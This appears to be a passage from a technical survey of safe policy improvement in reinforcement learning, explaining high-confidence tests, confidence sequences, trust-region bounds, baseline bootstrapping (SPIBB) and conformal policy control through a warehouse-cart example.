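Thomas and colleagues' online algorithm, Daedalus, repeats the procedure while the system runs. It keeps a list of approved policies, starting with only the initial policy. In each round, it runs the approved policy with the highest estimated performance for a fixed number of episodes. It adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the training data and the rest to the test data, then searches for one candidate policy and tests it. Daedalus adds the candidate to the list if it passes and has a higher estimated performance than every policy already there.

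Whenever Daedalus adds a policy to the list, it discards the test data and starts collecting a new set. The old data influenced which policy runs next, and that policy's trajectories will shape the next candidate, so a test of that candidate on the old data would no longer be independent. After a failed test, the cart continues with the same policy, so Daedalus can keep the test data and add to them.

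Daedalus2 never discards its test data, so its tests use more and more trajectories, but it loses the exact guarantee after the first policy change. Thomas and colleagues still recommend it. They expect the resulting bias to be small, and much smaller than the extra safety margin in the concentration inequality, but they do not prove this.

In the experiments, the floor stays at the initial policy's estimated performance. This protects the owner from ending up worse off than at the start, but not from losing later gains. If the cart's policy is worth 0.80, replacing it with one worth 0.55 would be a serious mistake, but it would not breach the floor of 0.54. The owner can raise the floor after each success, but later candidates then need stronger evidence to pass.

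### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on a four-by-four gridworld, Mountain Car, and a problem of choosing advertisements for website visitors, based on real data from a Fortune 20 company. They allowed an error rate of 5%.

On Mountain Car, policy improvements could pass the concentration inequality test with a single batch of 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation, but no change passed with 50. The bootstrap needed the least data, and improvements could pass it with as few as 50 trajectories. The t-test needed more data than the bootstrap but less than the concentration inequality. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods led directly to an optimal policy.

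Repeated small updates did better than one large update. With 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, the single-batch procedure with the t-test or bootstrap reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas and colleagues explain that Daedalus2 collects data from increasingly good policies, which makes it easier to show that even better policies are safe.

In the two-aisle example, a policy that goes left 70% of the time typically passes the t-test after about 230 test shifts of data from the baseline. If the cart then runs that policy, the 90/10 candidate needs about 130 test shifts of the new data to pass. The two steps take 360 test shifts in total, compared with 4,000 for a single step from the baseline.

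The algorithms made no errors on the gridworld or the advertising problem, and their error rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6%. The advertising result is weak evidence because each method had only ten runs. A method that failed in 5% of runs would still have a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. The error rates may also be low because the initial policies left a lot of room for improvement, so the search rarely proposed a policy below the floor, which is the only case where a test can go wrong.

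### Errors over many updates

The guarantee for Daedalus covers each update separately. The chance of at least one failure in $k$ updates is at most the sum of their error rates, $k\delta$ (the *union bound*). At 5% per update, this limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing about the run as a whole.

Thomas and colleagues' paper incorrectly gave $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$ as the limit on the probability of ever approving a bad policy, regardless of the number of updates. At 5% per update, this would mean at most a 10% chance, however long Daedalus ran. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to $\min\{1, k\delta\}$ for $k$ updates. Thomas adds that the true probability may be lower, but that the formula for independent updates, $1-(1-\delta)^k$, remains unproved here because the updates share training data. Even that formula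 gives a 64% chance after 20 updates at 5% each.

If the owner splits a 5% error allowance evenly across 50 updates, each is tested at 0.1%. The t-test then needs about 3.5 times as much data as at 5%, and the concentration inequality about twice as much. Stricter tests also make the semi-safe methods depend more on their false assumptions. At 0.1%, the bootstrap's bound depends on roughly the two lowest of its 2,000 simulated averages, and the t-test relies on the normal distribution far into its tail, where it is least likely to be accurate.

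### Watching one candidate as data arrive

A similar problem arises with just one candidate. Suppose the 60/40 policy narrowly fails its test, and we keep collecting more shifts and retesting it until it passes. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, point out that recomputing an ordinary confidence interval in this way invalidates its guarantee. Each new test is another chance for a lucky run of data to make a bad policy pass. For a candidate just below the floor, the chance of eventually passing can be far above 5%.

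A *confidence sequence* avoids this. Let $L_n$ be the lower bound after $n$ trajectories. An ordinary bound satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\rho(\pi_c) \ge L_n\right) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } n$$

whereas a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\rho(\pi_c) \ge L_n \text{ for every } n\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

The owner can therefore look after every shift and stop at any time, for any reason based on the data so far.

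Karampatziakis and colleagues construct such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against the claim that the candidate's performance is $v$. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after $n$ trajectories has

$$K_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_i \left(w_i R_i - v\right)\right)$$

where $w_i R_i$ is the weighted return of trajectory $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is a stake that the gambler chose before seeing it. The stakes must be small enough that wealth can never become negative. If the claim is true, each factor has an average of 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A result called *Ville's inequality* then limits the probability that wealth *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, one can reject the claim as soon as the gambler has 20. (Karampatziakis and colleagues add a second bet on the importance weight itself, which must average 1.)

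Suppose the gambler bets against the claim that the 60/40 candidate is worth 0.54 or less, with a stake of 0.5 each time. A recorded shift with five left turns has a weighted return of 0.49 and multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.97, while a shift with eight has a weighted return of 2.06 and multiplies it by 1.76. Wealth typically reaches 20 after about 110 shifts. The concentration inequality needs about 500 shifts, even though it allows only one look at the data. The t-test needs only 70, but it also allows only one look and depends on the normal approximation. A badly chosen stake would delay approval without raising the error rate.

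Karampatziakis and colleagues use this for what they call *gated deployment*. The existing policy keeps running and collecting data while the candidate waits. The candidate takes over once the confidence sequence shows that it is better, and the owner discards it if the sequence shows that it is worse. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, where each "action" was a guess at the digit, the candidate's accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher than the existing policy's. Gated deployment approved the candidate after 657 samples, without running it, at an error rate of 1%. An ordinary A/B test needed 440 samples, 220 from each policy, but it would have had to run the candidate even if the candidate had been worse.

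Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extend the method to data from a policy that changes as it learns, as in online improvement. Their bounds also do not depend on the largest possible weight. In their example, a trial assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000, so a bound based on the largest would be much too wide. The support condition still applies.

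Both papers study problems with one decision per case. A whole shift can count as a single decision, as in the example above, but the weights still grow quickly with the length of the shift.

### How fast a valid test can be

Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, calculates how much data any valid test needs to show that a candidate is better than the existing policy when episodes have several steps. The expected number of episodes is at least

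$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K^*}$$

Here $K^*$ is the smallest KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the true distribution of the recorded episodes to their distribution in any environment where the candidate is no better. If one of these environments would produce almost the same records as the true one, $K^*$ is small and the test must take a long time.

If such an environment could produce exactly the same records, $K^*$ is zero, and no valid test can approve the candidate with probability above $\delta$. This can happen when the existing policy never takes some of the candidate's actions. A test can then approve the candidate only if the candidate would still be better with the worst possible reward for those actions.

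Wang also constructed a betting test that approaches this limit. It adds side bets on which actions the existing policy will take, at odds that match that policy's probabilities. These bets gain nothing on average, but they can offset losses on the main bet, which allows larger stakes. The table compares typical numbers of episodes at an error rate of 0.1%. In the memory task, the candidate must remember a cue until the end of the episode.

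| Problem | Minimum for any valid test | Wang's betting test | Simple betting test | Concentration inequality from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 (approved in 91% of runs) |
| Memory task, two-step delay | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 |
| Small random problem | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 65,536 |

Part of the gap arises because Wang checked the 2015 inequality only each time the number of episodes had doubled. Most of it arises because the inequality is more conservative than the guarantee requires. With an allowed error rate of 5%, no candidate passed the inequality in 21,000 simulated runs where the candidate was not an improvement. Such candidates passed Wang's test in 2.5% of 6,300 runs, which is still within the allowance. The exact version of Wang's test is practical only for problems with up to a few thousand possible episodes, so Wang also gives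 a version that needs less computation for larger problems.

A confidence sequence is valid at all times but covers only one candidate, so an owner who starts a new sequence for each candidate must still divide the error allowance among them. The effect is moderate, since reducing the allowance from 5% to 0.1% raises Wang's minimum by a factor of 2.3. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) monitors six policies together on a simulated one-step problem and drops the clearly worse ones early. Waudby-Smith and colleagues mention another option, controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of approvals that are wrong. This is a weaker guarantee, since a rate of 5% would allow an average of one bad policy among 20 approved ones.

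### Keeping the baseline where the data do not decide

A candidate policy can fail its test because the data are unclear about a few of its choices, even if its other changes are clearly good. The mixed policies in Thomas and colleagues' search don't separate the unclear choices from the good changes, because they pull every choice towards the initial policy by the same fraction. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let the new policy *abstain* on the unclear cases. They study one-step decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient.

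Their algorithm first uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimated value, along with others that do nearly as well. Where one of these disagrees with the best policy, the data may not show which option is right, so the algorithm considers abstaining. It chooses where to abstain using the other half of the training data, with a small bonus for each abstention. The baseline decides those cases, and the algorithm tests the combined policy on separate data. Deferring to the baseline also makes the test more sensitive, because the two policies have identical estimates wherever they agree, so the noise there cancels.

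Sawarni and colleagues try several bonus sizes, each of which produces a candidate policy, and return the first candidate that passes the test. To account for the multiple comparisons, they divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With the five bonuses in their experiments, each test runs at 1% instead of 5%, which roughly doubles the data it needs. The test uses a normal approximation, so the method is semi-safe in Thomas and colleagues' terms.

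They compared it on simulated data with two versions of the 2015 procedure, and with a simpler method that tests the policy with the best estimated value without abstaining. Their method's error rate stayed at or below the allowed 5%. The simpler method did best with 500 or fewer records. From 1,000 records onwards, the method with abstention found improvements most often and had the largest average gain. These results support abstention when data are fairly plentiful, but they come from one family of artificial problems with a single decision each, so they don't show how well the method would work on a 20-step shift.

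*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a simpler fallback to language models. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model produces $N$ answers and a scoring rule picks one. The method chooses $N$ above 1 only if a lower bound shows an improvement over a single answer, where the bounds hold simultaneously for all values of $N$. Otherwise, it keeps $N = 1$. Its guarantee of doing no harm is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples.

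### Which data to collect

None of these tests provides a way to choose what data to collect. After a failed test, Daedalus runs the same policy again and gathers more of the same kind of data. When it has approved several policies, it runs only the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the cart has two approved policies, with values of 0.70 and 0.69, and the second often uses an aisle that the first almost never enters. Daedalus will tend to run only the first, although running the second would lower performance by only 0.01 per shift and would provide the data needed to test candidates that use that aisle.

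## Guaranteeing improvement by limiting change from a baseline

A small enough change to a policy cannot reduce its performance much. An owner who allows only policies close to one with known performance can therefore guarantee a minimum performance without testing each candidate. If the cart's baseline performance is 0.60 and no policy within a certain distance of it can perform more than 0.06 worse, all of those policies meet the floor of 0.54. That distance is hard to work out because the effects of a small change in action probabilities can add up over a long episode.

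### From changed actions to changed returns

The calculation compares single actions with the baseline's behaviour. Let $V_t(s)$ be the expected remaining return when the cart is in state $s$ at step $t$ and follows the baseline $\pi$. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the cart first takes action $a$ and then follows the baseline. The *advantage* of the action is $A_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)$.

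Now let the cart follow a new policy $\pi'$ for $T$ steps. On average, the advantage of the action at step $t$ equals

$$r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)$$

When we add these up over an episode, each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the total reward and the starting value $V_1(s_1)$ remain, and on average these are the two policies' returns:

$$\rho(\pi') - \rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

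This *performance-difference identity* is exact for any two policies. But the right side averages over the states that the new policy visits, while the data come from the baseline. Correcting for this with importance weights would bring back products of ratios over many steps. The methods in this section instead average over the baseline's states and bound the resulting error.

Kakade and Langford did this in 2002 for an algorithm called *conservative policy iteration*. In each round, the algorithm finds a greedy policy $\pi^+$, which takes the actions with the highest estimated advantages. The next policy follows $\pi^+$ with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise.

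Let $G$ be the total advantage of $\pi^+$'s actions in the states that the old policy visits. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so the mixture's expected gain is $\alpha G$ if it visits the same states. By step $t$, the probability that the cart has followed $\pi^+$ at least once is at most $\alpha(t-1)$. If it hasn't, its state has the same distribution as before. If it has, the estimated advantage of $\pi^+$ at that step can be wrong by up to $2A_{\max}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest average advantage or disadvantage of $\pi^+$ in any state. This error counts only when the cart follows $\pi^+$ at step $t$, which brings in another factor of $\alpha$. Adding up over the episode gives

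$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \rho(\pi) \;\ge\; \alpha G - \alpha^2 A_{\max}\, T(T-1)$$

The gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step always improves the policy if $G$ is positive, but that step may have to be tiny. Suppose $G$ is 0.20 and $A_{\max}$ is one parcel, or 0.05. Over 20 steps, the bound is $0.20\alpha - 19\alpha^2$, which is highest when $\alpha$ is about 0.5%. The guaranteed gain is then 0.0005, or one extra parcel every 95 shifts. An owner who only wants to stay above 0.54 can use an $\alpha$ of up to about 6%.

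Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that conservative policy iteration estimates advantages by restarting the environment from states drawn from a chosen distribution. This is possible in a simulator but usually not in a working warehouse.

### Trust regions and their approximations

*Trust Region Policy Optimization*, or TRPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, extends the bound to pairs of policies that are not mixtures of each other. This suits neural networks, where mixing in a new policy every round would mean storing all the old ones. The extended bound measures distance by the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, give a version that, for rewards between 0 and $R$, reads

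$$\rho(\pi') - \rho(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^3}\, \max_s\, \text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

where the states in the expectation come from the old policy and the actions from the new one.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ (a planning horizon of about 20 steps) and at most one parcel per step, the factor in front of the KL divergence is 760. The penalty stays within the cart's allowance of 0.06 only if the divergence is below 0.00008 in every state. An action with a probability of 0.50 could then rise to only about 0.506.

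That pace is too slow for training neural networks, so TRPO departs from the bound in several ways. It limits the average divergence over sampled states instead of the maximum over all states, and the user sets this limit, usually far higher than the bound would allow. It also replaces the objective with a linear approximation and the divergence with a quadratic one, and it estimates the advantages from limited data. Its widely used successor, PPO, drops the explicit limit on the divergence. Instead, its objective does not increase further when the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one moves beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Papini and colleagues credit TRPO with very good practical results but note that its approximations remove the rigorous guarantee of improvement, and that later versions have restored only part of it.

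### Choosing the step size and batch size

Papini and colleagues keep the guarantee by analysing a simpler method, *policy gradient*. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent uses a batch of episodes to estimate the gradient $g$, the direction in which performance rises fastest, and then moves the parameters a short distance in that direction.

For common families of policies, performance is a smooth function of the parameters, which means that its slope can change only at a limited rate $L$. Moving the parameters by $\Delta$ therefore changes performance by at least

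$$\Delta \cdot g - \frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

If the agent knew the gradient exactly, the best guaranteed gain would come from a step of $\Delta = g/L$. In practice it has an estimate $\hat{g}$ from $N$ episodes, with an error of at most $c/\sqrt{N}$ with high probability. Papini and colleagues find the step size and batch size that guarantee the most improvement per episode:

$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{g}}{2L}, \qquad N = \frac{4c^2}{\|\hat{g}\|^2}$$

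With this batch size, the error is at most half the length of the estimated gradient, so the step still improves performance, with a guaranteed gain of $\|\hat{g}\|^2/8L$. Since $N$ depends on a gradient not yet estimated, the Safe Policy Gradient algorithm collects episodes until the condition holds. It can also keep performance from falling at any point in learning, except with a chosen total probability of failure, by dividing that probability among the updates.

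An agent that starts above the floor then stays above it and also keeps its later gains, which a fixed floor does not protect. But learning is slow. In a one-dimensional control task with ten-step episodes, $L$ was about 200. With Papini and colleagues' constants for a common gradient estimator, one update at an error rate of 5% requires at least 3.9 million episodes when the gradient has length 1. This number quadruples when the gradient's length halves, and the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum. In five runs of this task, performance rose steadily, and the algorithm learned faster than an earlier method whose steps were mostly more than 100 times smaller.

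Papini and colleagues also offer a looser "milestone" rule, which lets performance fall to a chosen fraction of the best level so far. This speeds up learning and may suit an owner who can accept a temporary drop in performance. Under either rule, the agent can get stuck at a policy that every small change makes worse, even if a very different policy would be better.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

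The methods above limit change equally in all states, even though the data may be plentiful in some and scarce in others. Laroche and colleagues limit it only where the data are scarce. Their algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than $N_{\min}$ visits as uncertain.
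3. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the data.
4. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
5. Share out the remaining probability in each state so that the policy has the highest possible return in the estimated model.

Suppose a shift consists of two decisions, each worth up to 0.5. At the dock, the cart takes the left, middle or right aisle, and at the far end it returns by the ramp or the lift. The owner has 200 recorded shifts and sets $N_{\min}$ to 30.

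| State | Action | Baseline probability | True average | Visits | Recorded average | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dock | Middle | 0.48 | 0.35 | 96 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Dock | Right | 0.02 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Far end | Ramp | 0.95 | 0.30 | 190 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Far end | Lift | 0.05 | 0.36 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The baseline is worth 0.60. An ordinary learner would go by the recorded averages and always choose the right aisle and the ramp. Three of the four recorded trips down the right aisle happened to go well, but the aisle's true average is poor, so this policy is worth only 0.50 and falls below the floor. SPIBB keeps the probability of the right aisle at 2% and moves the left aisle's probability to the middle aisle. The choice at the far end stays the same, because fixing the lift's probability also fixes the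 ramp's. The new policy is worth 0.65, and the best possible policy, which takes the middle aisle and the lift, is worth 0.71.

A variant lets the policy lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. In this example, the policy would stop using the lift, which looks worse than the ramp, and end up at 0.647. The variant has no safety proof, but in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments it was safer and better than the original. They suggest that the baseline's rare actions tend to be bad, so dropping them usually helps. An early draft of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* tried removing all uncertain actions, which was often unsafe.

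Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets on a grid of 25 squares and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. The ordinary learner sometimes produced catastrophic policies even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. Both versions of SPIBB performed at least as well as the baseline, except for the original version with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. The 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues was also nearly safe, but its policies ended further from the optimum.

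On randomly generated problems with 50 states, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe when the baseline was very good. When the baseline was poor, the ordinary learner was also safe and improved faster on small datasets. A neural-network version of SPIBB improved on its baseline in a simulated helicopter task, where standard deep Q-learning made the policy much worse.

SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities, which a log may not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for finite problems when the agent estimates these probabilities from the data.

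### How much data the guarantee needs

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{(estimated gain)}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the expected return, and the estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the fitted model. The bound grows far more slowly with the length of the episode than the error of importance sampling does, because it contains no product of ratios. Also, $N_{\min}$ is the user's choice. If few pairs reach the threshold, the algorithm changes little but stays safe.

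The experiments used thresholds between about 5 and 20, which are much too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated the threshold needed for a useful guarantee on a small benchmark with 25 states and five actions, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The baseline has a value of about 30 and the best policy 43.1. Even to guarantee a loss of no more than 8, SPIBB would need 1,832,114 visits to a state-action pair before departing from the baseline there. That figure corresponds to an error rate of 95%. For the 5% they intended, their formula gives about 2.07 million. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would have returned the baseline.

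The two-decision example needs fewer visits, but still far more than 30. If we treat it as a problem with a planning horizon of two steps and ignore any estimated gain, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.06 requires about 244,000 visits. The theorem therefore does not explain SPIBB's good record at low thresholds, which comes from experiments on particular tasks.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a budget. The new policy may change any action's probability, but changes to less certain actions use up more of the budget. This method did better in experiments and came with a safety proof. Scholl and colleagues found that the proof relies on the false assumption that uncertainty can grow only slightly from one step to the next. If a state leads to one of $n$ others with equal probability, each of those has about $1/n$ of the data,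 so the uncertainty grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. For discount factors above 0.71, two successor states are enough to break the assumption.

A repaired version of the method also requires the new policy's actions in every state to look at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the returns that followed those actions in the data. In the boat problem, this version guaranteed a performance of 21.5, compared with the baseline's 29.5. With 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.7, about the same as the baseline. With a million steps, they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter error bound. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs even though it had to hold in only 99% of them, so it is probably much looser than necessary.

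### Comparing policies in the worst plausible model

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow took a different approach in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016). They consider the set $\Xi$ of all models that fit the data reasonably well and look for the policy with the best worst-case *improvement*:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \Xi} \left(\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M)\right)$$

The robust-regret criterion evaluates both policies under the same model $M$, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the owner cannot tell from the data whether the warehouse is usually busy or quiet. The baseline would be worth 0.50 in a busy warehouse and 0.70 in a quiet one, while a candidate would be worth 0.55 and 0.75. If the owner compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case, the candidate falls short by 0.15. But the candidate is better by 0.05 in either warehouse,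 so the robust-regret criterion accepts it. The criterion does not require the candidate to resemble the baseline.

Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues proposed approximations. Laroche and colleagues object that one approximation assumes no error in the transition probabilities along the baseline's path, and that it relies on a safety test that always failed in their experiments. For these reasons they left it out of their comparison, so their results do not show how well it performs.

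The simpler *robust MDP* method maximises the worst-case return without reference to a baseline. In the grid test, it learned to stay in the middle, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. Another approximation from the 2016 work subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. It did very well on average with a penalty of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like the ordinary learner and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. Tuning the penalty on a live system could easily lead the owner to deploy a bad policy.

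### Limits for large state spaces

Counting visits does not work when an agent sees camera images, because it may never see the same image twice. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead limits how much the policy can change at each update. For some $C$ between 1 and 2, the new probability of every action must lie between $2-C$ and $C$ times its old probability. The paper proves that repeated updates within these limits never reduce performance and eventually reach the best policy. The proof covers finite problems and assumes exact advantages and updates that account for every state.

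Their further results cover agents that learn a compressed description of the state and a model of how it changes. If the model is accurate on the current policy's data, it remains reasonably accurate for a new policy, as long as no action's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/\gamma$. Any improvement the new policy shows in the model then carries over to the real environment, minus an error term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 1.01, so a probability of 0.50 could rise to only about 0.505 in one update.

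The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limits with PPO's clipped objective, which discourages larger changes but does not rule them out. Delgrange and colleagues used the default settings of a public PPO implementation, which for Atari games normally allow ratios of up to 1.1 with a discount factor of 0.99. The condition for their model-based guarantee therefore probably did not hold in the main experiments. DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO on 57 Atari games. In a small maze with two similar-looking places that required different actions, its return was about 8, compared with 4.8 for PPO, which had learned to treat the two places as the same. These are good results for learning speed and representation, but game scores don't show whether any update made a policy worse.

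### Setting the limit from data

Most of these methods require someone to choose how much change to allow, and the theoretically safe amount is often too small to be useful. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the owner choose an acceptable level of harm and uses recorded data to find how much change that level permits.

The method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi_1$, which can come from any training process. It builds a policy between them by capping the optimised policy's probabilities at $\beta$ times the safe ones and rescaling:

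$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \min\left(\pi_1(a \mid s),\; \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid s)\right)$$

Suppose the safe policy takes a new route in 5% of shifts and the optimised policy takes it in 80%. With $\beta = 1$, the capped values are 0.05 for the new route and 0.20 for the old one, so after rescaling the cart takes the new route 20% of the time. With $\beta = 4$, this rises to 50%, and with $\beta = 16$ the cart follows the optimised policy. With a very small $\beta$, it follows the safe policy.

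The rescaling is impossible to compute directly for large sets of actions, such as all possible sentences. Instead, the program can draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$, repeating until it accepts one.

To choose $\beta$, the program starts from the smallest value and works upwards. At each value, it reweights the safe policy's recorded losses to estimate the expected loss of the capped policy. It also adds one imaginary trial with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight, to allow for the unknown loss of the next real trial. It chooses the last value before the estimate first exceeds the owner's limit $b$. The search starts from the safe end because the loss may rise and fall as $\beta$ grows, and a search from the other end could stop at a risky value that looks acceptable by chance.

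Suppose the cart damages a parcel in 30% of shifts on the new route and 2% on the old one, and the owner will accept damage in up to 10% of shifts. With unlimited data, the right cap is 1.6, which puts the cart on the new route 29% of the time. Now suppose only 200 shifts were recorded, and the cart damaged a parcel in three of the ten on the new route and four of the 190 on the old one. The imaginary trial lowers the cap to 1.09, and the cart takes the new route 21% of the time. Its true damage rate is then about 8%.

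### The stability term and the average guarantee

Choosing $\beta$ on the same data that justify it would normally bias the result, as it does when a program tests many candidates on shared data. Prinster and colleagues account for this with a term for *stability*. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \;\le\; b + \max(b,\, 1-b)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one recorded trial replaces another. If $b$ is 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 0.145 instead of 0.10. In the example, one more damaged parcel on the new route would lower the cap from 1.09 to 0.81, a large change, but replacing one undamaged shift with another on the same route would change nothing. More data make the cap more stable.

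The theorem assumes that the safe policy meets the limit, that the environment does not change, and that both policies give some probability to the same actions. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate over several rounds. The experiments use approximations, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration data and the situations that the agent meets. Like a condition that averages over all runs of a learning algorithm, it can hold even if an unlucky owner gets a very harmful policy. The tests in the previous section directly limit the probability of such an outcome. One could impose the cart's floor by treating a whole shift as one action, defining the loss as one minus the return and setting $b$ to 0.46, but the floor would still apply only to an average over datasets.

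In the most demanding experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Many sequences were infeasible, meaning they broke the problem's constraints, and without control their share soon rose above 80%. Control kept this share down while the designs continued to improve. Moderate limits on the share, above 0.6, gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. But a limit of 0.6 still lets most proposals fail, which is tolerable only because a failed sequence does little harm beyond wasting a trial.

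In another experiment, a program chose which data to collect for three prediction problems. Conformal policy control kept violations at the 20% target while the predictions improved, in some cases more than without control. In a two-dimensional optimisation task with a 40% limit, it stayed well below the limit at all three settings tested, while the standard method exceeded the limit. Rewards were similar or slightly better with control.

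Prinster and colleagues also tested a related calibration method on medical question answering, where a program removes claims from answers that a language model has already written. Calibration sets the confidence threshold for keeping a claim. The share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the program kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This supports the calibration technique, but the test didn't involve controlling a policy, so it isn't evidence about exploration.

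### Learning about what the baseline rarely does

A learner that copies its baseline where data are scarce will collect little new data there. In the two-decision example, the lift is better than the ramp, but it looked worse after ten trips. The SPIBB variant that drops unpromising actions would stop using the lift and so never discover the mistake. The policy would be safe, but its performance would stay at about 0.65 when 0.71 is possible.

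Laroche and colleagues designed SPIBB for a single fixed dataset, such as when a company updates many devices at once and cannot correct them quickly. There may never be another round of data in that setting, so the objection matters little. For repeated rounds, they suggest it may be better to keep the uncertain actions, as the original version does. The cart would then take the lift in 5% of shifts and reach 30 trips after about 600 shifts in total. If the average by then is close to the true one, SPIBB switches to the lift and the policy's value rises to 0.707.

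This answer works only at the low threshold. The guarantee requires 244,000 visits, which would take the cart almost five million shifts. The answer also depends on the baseline's randomness, because neither version of SPIBB will ever take the lift if the baseline never does.

Methods that measure change from the *latest* policy can move further from the baseline, because small steps accumulate. If each update can multiply an action's probability by 1.01, raising it from 5% to 50% takes about 230 updates. But the agent raises the probability only if the action already looks good. The lift looks bad in the first 200 shifts, so the agent would use it less often and take longer to collect the data that could correct its estimate.

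Conformal policy control answers the objection better, because it can raise the probability of a rare action before there is much data about it. In the new-route example, the next 200 shifts would include about 43 trips on that route, compared with ten under the safe policy. The next calibration could use these trips to set a more accurate cap. Still, the optimised policy determines which actions become more common, and it usually favours those with high estimated rewards. If it does not favour the lift, only the rescaling can make the cart use the lift more often than under the safe policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

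## Why several different safe policies can teach more than one

A cart that stays close to its baseline learns slowly about a lift that the baseline rarely uses. It would learn faster from a policy that uses the lift often, provided that policy had already passed a test against the performance floor. Cohen and colleagues propose running several different vetted policies in each round and dividing the episodes among them. They argue that many different policies perform about equally well, that data from a single policy make it easiest to approve near copies of it, and that data from several policies give other candidates a fairer chance of approval. The policies approved this way should also be more varied, which should make the next round's data more varied.

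### The fast-and-safe improvement problem

Cohen and colleagues start from an initial policy $\pi_0$, a floor $\rho_-$ and an error rate $\delta$. Over $d$ rounds, the learner runs policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_d$. The *fast-and-safe improvement problem* is

$$\max\; \rho(\pi_d) - \rho(\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_i) \ge \rho_- \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, d$$

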